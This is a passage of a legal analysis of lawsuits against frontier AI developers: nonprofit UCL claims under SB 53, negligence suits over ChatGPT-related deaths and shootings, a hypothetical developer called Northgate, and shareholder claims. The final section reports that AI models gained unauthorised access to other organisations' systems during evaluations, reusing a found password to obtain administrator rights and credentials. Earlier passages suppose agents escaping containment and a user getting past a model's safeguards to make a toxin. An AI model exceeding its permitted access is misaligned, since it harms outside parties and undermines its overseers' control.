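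Private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties or damages under the UCL. They can ask for an order to stop the practice and for the return of money the company wrongly took from them. The nonprofits could therefore enforce SB 53's duties without seeking its fines, which the law reserves to the attorney general.

SB 53 created a new duty to follow a safety framework and named one official to enforce it, so the companies can still plausibly argue that the legislature wanted that official to decide which unclear promises were worth a lawsuit. A judge should probably still allow borrowing, but no appeals court has settled the point. If a court refused, *Zhang* suggests that a group could still sue a company for falsely saying it had followed its plan, because the False Advertising Law would prohibit that statement even without SB 53.

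SB 53 could also help the five defendants. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court said that plaintiffs cannot use the UCL to attack conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. The companies can argue that the legislature considered frontier AI in 2025 and chose to require plans and disclosures while letting development continue. The groups can reply that the court, in the same decision, distinguished permitting an activity from merely failing to ban it.

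The unfair branch can cover conduct even if it doesn't violate any other law, but California's appeals courts disagree about how to apply it. Some weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, which would require a judge to compare an uncertain chance of catastrophe with the value of everything people do with advanced AI. Others require the plaintiff to tie the unfairness to a policy in a particular law. A group with evidence that a developer broke its safety plan would do better under the second test, because SB 53 expresses a clear policy that developers should follow their plans.

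### Lost money or property

Until 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the public, and Stop Youth Addiction did so without having lost anything. Some lawyers exploited this by suing small businesses over technical violations and demanding quick settlements. Voters responded with Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an "injury in fact" and lost money or property because of the practice.

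The loss can be small, as it was for the buyers of mislabelled locks in *Kwikset*. The state's supreme court also said in that case that a plaintiff can qualify by having to spend money it would not otherwise have needed to.

That helps an advocacy group, which usually buys nothing from the company it wants to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association objected to an Aetna policy that discouraged doctors from referring patients outside the insurer's network. The association's staff had spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours looking into the policy, advising doctors and contacting regulators. The court held that those hours could count as lost money or property, because the association paid for staff time it would have used for other work.

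The court set conditions to prevent groups from creating their own injuries. A group must already have had a genuine mission that the practice threatens, and must have diverted resources to counter the practice. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count as diverted resources.

ABC News reports that the four nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to address the harms each company's models could cause. EconoTimes adds that Irreplaceable Education Fund shifted money or staff from other work to AI risks. If the nonprofits can support this with timesheets or cancelled projects, their claim will closely resemble the medical association's.

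The Alliance for Secure AI may have more trouble, because AI risk is its normal work. If its staff would have campaigned about AI all year anyway, the companies can ask what the Alliance gave up. The Alliance could show that it dropped another AI project, such as one on jobs, to deal with escaped agents. Public Citizen has a broader consumer mission, so it should have an easier time showing that it diverted resources, although the companies may say that it just chose a new campaign.

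The groups must also link the loss to each defendant. Suppose a group spent 300 hours helping public agencies guard against AI agents after the Hugging Face attack. It could plausibly trace those hours to OpenAI's conduct, but Meta could object that it had nothing to do with the attack. To sue Meta, the group would need to identify work it did because of Meta's models.

The federal courts have recently become stricter about this kind of injury. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical associations challenged the rules for an abortion drug. The US Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against a policy. The AI companies may urge California's courts to follow that decision, especially since Proposition 64 took the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law. But California's supreme court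 has the final say on what a California statute means, and a trial judge in San Francisco has to follow its *Aetna* decision. The nonprofits therefore have a better chance in state court than in federal court.

### Why a judge might refuse to halt development

The nonprofits don't have to wait for a catastrophe, because the UCL allows a judge to stop anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, and money cannot repair the harm they fear. But they would have to show that the harm is likely enough, and that the court order they want would prevent enough of it, to justify the burden the order would impose. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* says lawyers are sceptical that anyone can sue to stop an AI catastrophe before it happens. Hetzscholdt also considers the order the hardest part of the case.

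One difficulty is defining "more capable." A company might train a model that writes better software than its predecessor but does worse at biology. It might also make an old model far more useful by giving it better tools. A company that violates a court order risks punishment for contempt, so a judge has to write the order clearly enough for the company's engineers to know which of these changes they may make. The restriction on AI research would raise similar questions. If an engineer approves an agent's plan in the morning and reads its results in the evening, it is not obvious whether the agent has worked autonomously.

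The order would also apply only to the defendants. If other developers, including ones in China, kept going, the world might lose some useful research and gain little safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has avoided large-scale AI regulation partly because it fears losing ground to China.

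A single court order against five leading developers would partly answer this objection. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because it did not want to stop alone while less careful rivals continued. An order would greatly reduce that problem, since each company would know that the other four had to stop too. It might also protect them from a different kind of lawsuit. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in September of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which the plaintiffs say may harm paying subscribers. The companies would be in a stronger position against such a claim if a judge had ordered them to stop than if they had privately agreed to.

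A judge may still think the decision belongs to legislators. California courts can decline a UCL claim if granting it would mean setting complex policy or doing a regulator's job. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a state appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to enforce nurse-staffing requirements across a group of nursing homes, because the judge would have had to work out how much care the homes needed to provide. Deciding how capable AI should become would involve a judge much more deeply in policy.

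The groups can reply that nobody else is making the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, which asks companies to commission outside safety checks, but EconoTimes notes that it has no mandatory timeline or sanctions. This explains why the groups went to court, but a judge still lacks a regulator's staff and technical knowledge.

The groups also might not have enough money to get a halt before trial. A California judge who grants a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while the case continues, must normally require the plaintiff to post security. This covers the defendant's losses if the order turns out to have been wrong. A halt could cost the five companies billions of dollars, far more than four nonprofits could cover. A judge can excuse a plaintiff who cannot afford the security, but must consider how badly doing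 so would hurt the defendant. The attorney general does not have to post security.

### An order to follow the plan

A group would have an easier time asking a judge to hold a company to its published plan. The company has already chosen a safety standard, so the judge would not have to invent one or decide how dangerous AI is. If the company had promised an outside test before release, the order could require that test. The company would have trouble arguing that a test it had promised was impossible, and delaying one product for a few weeks would cost much less than stopping all its research.

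Some promises, such as "implement appropriate safeguards", would still be too vague to enforce by court order. Court orders work better for promises to publish reports by set dates, use named reviewers or run required tests.

If a judge orders a company to follow its safety plan, the company could also comply by deleting the promise at issue, and the order would then protect nobody. To prevent this, the judge could require the company to give the plaintiffs 60 days' notice before changing that section, or to complete the promised test for models already on sale. A judge would be less willing to forbid all changes to the plan, since SB 53 allows changes and some of them improve safety.

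Sometimes a group could get only a correction. For example, a company that falsely said it monitored all its agents might have to publish an accurate account of its monitoring. This would not immediately make the agents safer, but customers and regulators could act on the information.

Attorney General Bonta's suit, which accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own internal policies, is closer to this model than the nonprofits' suit. The California Department of Justice accepts that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs and economic growth, and a judge could order better monitoring without deciding whether OpenAI should build advanced AI.

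Florida's request falls between the two. In September the state asked the judge in its case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reported in mid-November that the request was still pending. OpenAI could keep developing models under such an order if it accepted supervision, so the judge would not have to limit how capable the models could become.

### How the defendants have responded

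Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Bot Mutiny found no court filing from any defendant and no ruling by 13 November. Defendants in California generally have 30 days to respond after a plaintiff formally delivers the complaint, so the first responses were not due before 12 December.

The defendants will probably respond first with a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss. The judge would consider whether the groups have standing, whether they have identified an unlawful or unfair practice, and perhaps whether a court should address the subject at all. If the judge refused the order the groups requested, the case would not necessarily end, because a judge can grant a narrower one. For instance, the judge could let the hacking claims proceed while making clear that a general freeze was unlikely.

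OpenAI could also argue that a court order is unnecessary. Drew Pusateri, who speaks for OpenAI, answered Florida's request by saying that training of its most capable models was on hold and would restart only once the company had more safeguards. A judge is less likely to order a company to stop something it has already stopped, but a voluntary pause is weak protection if the company can end it whenever it likes. OpenAI's objection that California singled it out would be harder to make against the nonprofits, which sued five developers.

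### Northgate and the biosecurity charity

Suppose that since 2015 a charity has trained hospital laboratories to prepare for disease outbreaks. It learns from Northgate's risk report that no outside organisation tested the new model's safeguards. The charity cancels a training course and spends 250 staff hours warning laboratories and helping them screen suspicious orders. Its lawyers then spend 80 hours preparing a lawsuit.

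The 250 hours, but not the 80, could give the charity standing even if nobody has used the model to make a weapon. If the charity had only published an article criticising Northgate, its claim would be weaker, because Northgate could say that the charity normally publishes articles.

The charity could borrow SB 53 and argue that Northgate failed to comply with its own framework. The test result is redacted, but the charity might support its belief that the model crossed the threshold by pointing to an earlier statement by Northgate that its next model would probably do so, or to independent tests in which the model gave expert-level help.

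If the charity survived a demurrer, it could ask the judge to stop Northgate from selling the model until an outside organisation had tested the safeguards. Northgate would know exactly what the order required, and the judge would not need to decide whether anyone should build such a model. The charity should also ask for advance notice of any change to the framework, because otherwise Northgate could remove the testing promise before it released its next model.

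## Can injured people use the documents to prove negligence?

People injured through an AI system can use its developer's safety documents to show what the company knew and which precautions it thought sensible. The documents are much less useful for proving that the company owed the victim a duty of care or that its carelessness caused the injury, and many of these suits are likely to fail on those questions. Families have quoted OpenAI's system cards and behaviour rules in suits over deaths, but judges have so far ruled mostly on procedure.

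### What the plaintiff has to prove

Negligence has four elements, and a safety document contributes something different to each.

| Element | What the plaintiff must show | What a safety document can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The company had to take care to protect people like her | Evidence that the company foresaw this kind of harm |
| Breach | The company took less care than a reasonable company would | The precautions the company considered practical, and sometimes proof that it skipped one |
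| Causation | The lack of care led to the injury, without too remote a connection | Test results on how much the model helps an attacker |
| Harm | She suffered an injury or loss that the law compensates | Very little, because medical records and bills prove this |

An injured person suing for negligence doesn't need to have read the document, so she avoids the main obstacle to a consumer's deception claim. She can also collect damages, which private plaintiffs cannot get under the Unfair Competition Law.

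### A company's own rules as evidence of care

In January 1962 a Los Angeles police officer driving to a suspected bank robbery collided with Arthur Dillenbeck's car at an intersection. Dillenbeck died two days later. Witnesses said the officer drove through a red light at 40 to 60 miles an hour. Police training bulletins advised officers to slow to about 15 miles an hour when crossing a blind intersection against a signal, but the trial judge would not let the jury see them, and the city won.

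The California Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968). It reasoned that an employer's safety rule reflects an "informed judgment" about which precautions are feasible without impeding the work. The rule can help jurors who otherwise have only the vague standard of "due care" to apply. But it is only evidence, and a jury may decide that reasonable care required more or less than the rule did.

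The city had argued that the bulletins were merely informative and left officers too much discretion to count as rules. The court asked whether the text was specific enough to show how the employer had balanced safety against efficiency, and noted that earlier courts had admitted rules with phrases such as "when practicable". A court can therefore let a jury consider a framework even if its wording is too loose to enforce as a contract. A slogan about safety being "core to our mission" would not be specific enough, but OpenAI's promise of safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk might be, especially alongside records of what the company thought sufficient.

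The court also allowed the jury to treat an employee's failure to follow a safety rule as evidence of carelessness, regardless of the rule's merits. If the officer knew more than most drivers about the risks of emergency driving, the jury should compare him with a careful person who knew as much. This principle could raise the standard considerably for frontier developers, because they know far more about their models than anyone else does.

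A company can reply that it wrote the rule out of an "excess of caution" and that reasonable care requires less. Some AI developers could plausibly say this. Anthropic, for example, presents its stricter safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, so it could deny that a reasonable company would adopt them if others did not. A developer might also repeat the objection of the two dissenting judges in Dillenbeck, who said the majority had taken a few sentences from what were really written lectures.

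Violating a statute is stronger evidence of negligence than violating a company rule. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute and the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was designed to prevent, to someone it was designed to protect. Lawyers call this negligence per se. In *Elsner v. Uveges* (2004), the Supreme Court of California described the use of statutes to establish a duty or standard of care as a long-standing rule. A victim could argue that a developer violated SB 53 by ignoring its own framework and should therefore be presumed negligent.

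The developer could argue that SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, so the presumption should not cover a single poisoning. Some California appeals courts also say that the presumption helps prove only breach, and that the plaintiff must establish a duty of care from another source.

### Do voluntary standards already carry legal force?

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force through existing tort law", because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common. A voluntary guide, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, could then help define reasonable care without new legislation.

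They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but the court still found a breach, after weighing the cost of a radio against the cargo lost for want of one. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that opinion, later turned the comparison into a formula. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

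B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an outside test of a model's safeguards costs $3 million, including the delay, and an attack would do $10 billion of damage. If the test reduces the chance of an attack by one in 10,000, it prevents an expected $1 million of damage, and skipping it looks reasonable. If the reduction is one in 1,000, the expected saving is $10 million, and skipping the test looks careless. A risk report could supply some of these figures, although developers rarely publish probabilities.

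The tugboat case also shows that a company can follow its industry's usual practice and still be negligent. Even if a developer fully complied with a weak framework, an injured person could argue that a reasonable company would have done more.

Still, a voluntary standard may persuade a jury but doesn't bind it, so "legal force" is too strong a description. The standard can also help show how much care the company should have taken, but that matters only if the company owed the plaintiff a duty of care.

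### When announcing a protection creates a duty

American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from dangers they didn't create. Under an exception called negligent undertaking, someone who takes on the job of protecting another person may have to do it carefully, even if they had no legal duty to take it on.

The usual statement of this rule comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law that many courts follow. Section 323 applies when the defendant undertakes to protect the person who is later hurt. Section 324A applies when the defendant provides a service to one party that it should recognise as necessary to protect someone else. Under both sections, the plaintiff must have suffered physical harm and must show either that the defendant's carelessness increased the risk or that somebody relied on the undertaking. Under Section 324A, the plaintiff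 can instead show that the defendant took over a duty that someone else owed to the plaintiff.

A safety framework somewhat resembles an undertaking to protect the public, but the Restatement leaves open whether a promise counts as an undertaking if the defendant never begins to carry it out. A developer that announced a monitoring system and never built it could therefore argue that it had not undertaken anything.

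Increased risk is also hard to prove, as *Paz v. State of California* (2000) shows. A motorcyclist crashed at a dangerous intersection where property developers had not yet installed the required traffic signals. The state's supreme court ruled against him, partly because the delay had not made the intersection any more dangerous than before. An AI company could make the same argument about a missing safeguard.

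Victims of an attack will rarely have relied on the framework either, since most will never have heard of it. But under section 324A, someone else's reliance can be enough. For example, a cloud provider might switch off one of its own defences because a developer has promised to contain its agents. If the agents escape and interfere with a hospital's equipment, injured patients could cite the provider's reliance.

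Parents have a simpler claim. A mother might stop checking her son's conversations because a chatbot company promises to alert her to signs of self-harm. She has then changed her behaviour because of a specific promise. If the company carelessly lets the alerts fail, she can argue that her son was worse off than if it had promised nothing.

### Knowledge of the danger and punitive damages

A risk report can prove foreseeability almost by itself. A company that has tested whether its model helps people make weapons, and published a warning about the result, will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen such an attack. The report is stronger evidence the more closely it describes what later happened. A prospectus that warns about almost everything is weaker evidence that the company expected any particular harm.

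The same evidence can support punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish the defendant. In California, the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. The plaintiff must also connect a company's misconduct to an officer, director or managing agent. Safety documents can help show this connection because some, such as Anthropic's risk reports, go to the board.

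The Ford Pinto litigation shows how damaging internal documents can be. Plaintiffs in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) used crash tests and cost estimates to argue that Ford's managers knew the car's fuel tank was dangerous and could have fixed it cheaply. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the smaller sum.

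A jury would read a typical risk report quite differently, because it describes the company's efforts to reduce the danger as well as the danger. If the company made those efforts honestly and got something wrong, it may have been careless without consciously disregarding anyone's safety. Its position is much worse if executives wrote that a safeguard was necessary and then released the model without it.

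### Which statements the jury can see

The court in Dillenbeck admitted the police bulletins despite the hearsay rule, treating them as the city's implied admissions about what due care required.

Internal messages are harder to use than official documents. In federal court, an employee's statement about her work generally counts as the company's own statement if she made it while employed there. California courts are stricter and usually require that she had authority to speak for the company. A California court might therefore not admit an engineer's message that "these safeguards don't work" to prove that they didn't work. It could still admit the message to show that her managers had been warned.

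Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code also bars plaintiffs from using precautions taken after an injury to prove that the defendant had been negligent, since companies might otherwise hesitate to fix a danger. If a developer adds outside testing to its framework after an attack, the victims cannot present the change as an admission of fault. They may be able to mention it for another purpose, such as rebutting a claim that outside testing was impossible.

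The rule does not protect changes made before the injury. A company that weakened its framework in February and injured someone in April would have to explain the February amendment to the jury. Many federal courts also distinguish a repair from an investigation into what went wrong, so plaintiffs can sometimes use a candid incident report as evidence even when they can't use the repair.

### How families have used OpenAI's documents

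Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, written by the law firm Edelson PC, relies heavily on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with a Model Spec that instructed the assistant to let users "feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, according to the complaint, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section that only urged care.

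The Raines mainly argue that OpenAI's new rules were themselves careless, rather than that OpenAI broke its rules. The old rules are good evidence that a stricter approach was feasible, since OpenAI had used it for almost two years. OpenAI could answer that under the 2024 rules, ChatGPT was also supposed to encourage people to seek support and give them crisis resources, and that a blunt refusal might leave a distressed person more alone.

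The family also uses the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published four months after Adam's death. Edelson PC reads it as showing that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o with single prompts, on which the model scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions. In longer conversations, which are closer to how Adam used it, the score fell to 73.5%. OpenAI could object that the longer tests are a later precaution that section 1151 excludes. The Raines could reply that the scores describe the model Adam used. They also bring strict product liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness, and California's supreme court has held that section 1151 does not apply to such claims.

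On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. This helps show that OpenAI knew about the problem, but the Raines still need to show that it knew before April. Their argument based on the Preparedness Framework is weaker. Like Florida, they say OpenAI rushed the testing that the framework required, but that testing was for catastrophic risks and might not have revealed anything about suicide even if done properly.

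Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI blames misuse of ChatGPT and says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

The suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, use a rule that OpenAI applied internally. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning" and banned it without telling the police. OpenAI says her activity did not meet its threshold for a referral, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson PC, the firm representing the families.

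Both sides can use that threshold. OpenAI can argue that it had a sensible rule and followed it, while the families can argue that its own specialists thought the police should know. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the later suits allege that public relations officials, including chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, overrode the safety team's recommendation to report the account to the authorities. If the families can prove this, it would help them seek punitive damages, because it would show that a senior executive knew of the danger.

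### What courts have ruled so far

California has coordinated the GPT-4o suits from several counties before one San Francisco court, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) listed 12 cases when it described the order. Of the eight cases discussed in the motion for coordination, five were over deaths and four relied on negligence per se.

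Plaintiffs have won some procedural rulings. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a wrongful-death suit while related state cases continued (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In December, a judge in California ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Neither ruling decides whether OpenAI was negligent.

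In another San Francisco suit, a woman says that ChatGPT reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025, but that the company later restored his access and ignored her warnings. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge kept the account blocked. She also alleges that OpenAI has never mentioned the flag in its system cards or other published documents. A plaintiff can therefore use such an omission to suggest that the company knew more than it told the public.

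A suit against another developer, the companion chatbot company Character.AI, got somewhat further. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go forward, including negligence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury considered the evidence.

### Does a developer owe care to strangers?

OpenAI's main defence in the Tumbler Ridge suits is that it owed the victims no duty. By September, it had filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In new filings on 7 December, it argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*). OpenAI makes a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, adding that it could not have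 known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. That duty depends on the special relationship between therapist and patient. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would not need to show such a relationship if they prove that ChatGPT itself made the attack more likely, because people owe ordinary care over risks they create. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

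Foreseeing a danger doesn't always create a duty to prevent it. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's FaceTime video service hit a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Apple had patented a system to lock drivers out of such features and described the danger in its patent application, but hadn't put the system in the phone. A California appeals court held that Apple owed the family no duty. An AI developer could cite the decision to argue that it doesn't have a duty to protect everyone from a danger just because it wrote about the danger, or even invented a safeguard.

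The social media lawsuits show another limit on duty. School districts in California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island sued Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok over the cost of dealing with students' mental health and behaviour. Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed such claims in 2024 (Insurance Journal, 2024). The districts had not themselves become addicted or suffered physical injury, and she wrote that there must be limits on liability. In November 2026 a state appeals court agreed that the four districts could not sue for negligence or nuisance, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

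The districts struggled more because the harm reached them through somebody else than because it was unforeseeable. An individual user, a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child, has done much better. She won a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google, which a Los Angeles judge refused to overturn (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Similarly, people physically injured in an AI-assisted attack would have a stronger claim than a city that paid for emergency services.

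Federal courts may be more receptive to indirect victims. In *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California mostly rejected the companies' argument that the school districts' injuries were too remote, and called negligence "a flexible mechanism". But she was predicting how state courts would apply state law, so the state appeals court's later decision should carry more weight on California negligence.

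### When a criminal comes between the company and the victim

In the attacks that most worry developers, a criminal deliberately uses the model to hurt people. The company will say that the criminal caused the injuries.

This argument succeeded in New York in November 2026. Survivors and relatives of people killed in a racist mass shooting in Buffalo had sued social media companies, alleging that addictive platforms helped radicalise the gunman. The state's highest court dismissed the claims 4–3 (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). On the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit, the majority held that the gunman's actions were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the deciding vote, stressed how carefully he had planned the attack and how widely liability might otherwise spread.

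An AI developer couldn't rely on the decision too confidently. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, notes that the majority confined it to the case's "unusual facts", and he doubts that the judges meant the short opinion to be a precedent. The platforms also weren't built or tested with mass murder in mind, whereas a developer that sets a bioweapons threshold has identified the crime it wants to prevent.

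California courts have long held that a defendant can still be liable for harm caused by someone else's crime if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), young men started an unattended bulldozer, could not stop it and left it to crash into a home. The state's supreme court held that the owner had a duty to guard against that kind of misuse. Kierans and colleagues point to a similar principle for nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if their own security was inadequate.

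The plaintiff must also show that the company's carelessness made a difference. The criminal might have succeeded anyway with a textbook or a rival's model. A skipped test matters only if it would have led the company to fix the weakness that the criminal used.

Victims of a catastrophe could go uncompensated under negligence law simply because the harm is so large. The defendant may be unable to pay the damages, and California's supreme court has sometimes refused to recognise a duty because liability would have no sensible limit. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), it accepted that an employee could foreseeably carry Covid-19 home to his wife, but held that the employer owed her no duty, partly because so many people could bring similar claims. For nuclear accidents, Congress set separate rules that require insurance and cap the operators' liability. Kierans and colleagues observe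 that the cap limits what victims receive without reducing the danger.

### Northgate after an attack

A man with an undergraduate degree in biology gets past the safeguards on Northgate's model. With its help he makes a toxin and releases it in a railway station. The attack kills 12 people and seriously injures 60, and the victims sue.

Northgate will say it owed no duty of care to people who never used its product. The victims can answer that Northgate created the risk by releasing the model, and that its framework described this kind of attack. They suffered physical injuries, unlike the school districts, so a California judge would probably let their claim past a demurrer. A claim from a café that only lost customers while the station was closed would probably fail.

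Northgate's promise of an outside test is good evidence that skipping the test breached its duty of care. Northgate would have to persuade the jury that the promised test was more than reasonable care required, or that its staff's own test was just as good. The victims would have a stronger claim in ordinary negligence than in negligent undertaking, because none of them relied on the promise and Northgate could use *Paz* to argue that skipping the test left the model no more dangerous than before.

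The redacted threshold result could decide the case on causation. Suppose Northgate had asked people with similar training to attempt a harmless version of the task, and 5% succeeded without the model and 45% with it. If the attacker resembled them, about 89% of his chance of success came from the model ((45 − 5) ÷ 45 ≈ 0.89), which is well above the "more likely than not" standard. But if a rival's model would have given him a 30% chance, Northgate's share falls to a third, and the victims would need other evidence, such as records showing that he had tried the rival's model and failed.

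The victims must also prove that an outside tester would have found the weakness. After the attack, Northgate hires one, who finds it in two days. Section 1151 bars the victims from using the hiring as proof of negligence, but their own expert could repeat the test on the version the attacker used.

Punitive damages look unlikely if Northgate's executives honestly believed the internal test was enough. That belief would be much harder to defend if they had received an email saying that staff had not tried the attacker's method and that an outside tester would need another month.

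## Can shareholders sue over safety statements?

Shareholders can sue a developer if they lost money on its shares because of a false or misleading safety statement. The claim is easiest to prove when the statement appears in the documents for a share offering, because shareholders then don't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone. Investors in oil and mining companies have recovered hundreds of millions of dollars in suits over safety statements after fatal accidents. As of early December 2026, no shareholder appears to have sued a frontier developer over what it said about catastrophic risk.

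### The two main claims

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*) covers the registration statement, including the prospectus. Buyers of the shares can sue if the statement misstated a material fact, or left out one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They can sue the company, its directors, everyone who signed the statement, and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares). Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and believed what the document said. The company can't use that defence, so it is liable even for an honest mistake.

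Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted under a 1934 act, prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling securities. It can cover a blog post, an interview or a safety framework if investors would pay attention to it. A shareholder who sues must prove that the defendant intended to deceive or, in most courts, was seriously reckless. She must also show that she relied on the statement. She may not need to have read it, because when shares trade in an efficient market, courts presume that the price reflects public statements and that investors rely on the price.

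| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | The registration statement, as it stood when it took effect | Any statement connected with trading in the shares |
| Company's state of mind | Irrelevant | Intent to deceive, or serious recklessness |
| Who can sue | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering | Investors who traded at a price that the statement distorted |
| Time limit | One year from discovery and three years from the offering | Two years from discovery and five years from the violation |

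Fraud suits are difficult to start. A 1995 law requires the complaint to contain facts that strongly suggest intent to defraud, and the Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that fraud must be at least as convincing an explanation for those facts as an innocent one. The same law normally stops discovery until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss, so a shareholder who suspects that a developer skipped a safety test needs evidence from elsewhere, such as former employees, a watchdog or an attorney general's complaint.

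### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, amended it in November, and sold 980 million shares at $83 each. Section 11 applies to the final version, so shareholders could not use it to sue over a sentence that Anthropic removed after October. The prospectus's risk warnings run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

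In its SEC filing, Anthropic introduces the largest danger cautiously, writing that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could threaten humanity (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it is "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

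A plaintiff could turn that objection into a legal argument. An investor might read the sentence as describing a debate among researchers, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, as Nolan notes. But Amodei gave that estimate in public, so in a fraud suit Anthropic could say that the share price already reflected it. Under Section 11, a buyer who knew about the estimate can't recover.

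Anthropic's statements about its commitment to safety are mostly too general to prove false. The founders' letter to shareholders calls the company "a deeply values-driven organization", and Anthropic says it believes that frontier developers "must invest in safety and alignment" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). A judge would probably treat both statements as puffery.

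Anthropic is more specific about incidents. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. A plaintiff could check that statement against the company's logs and internal messages if she could obtain them.

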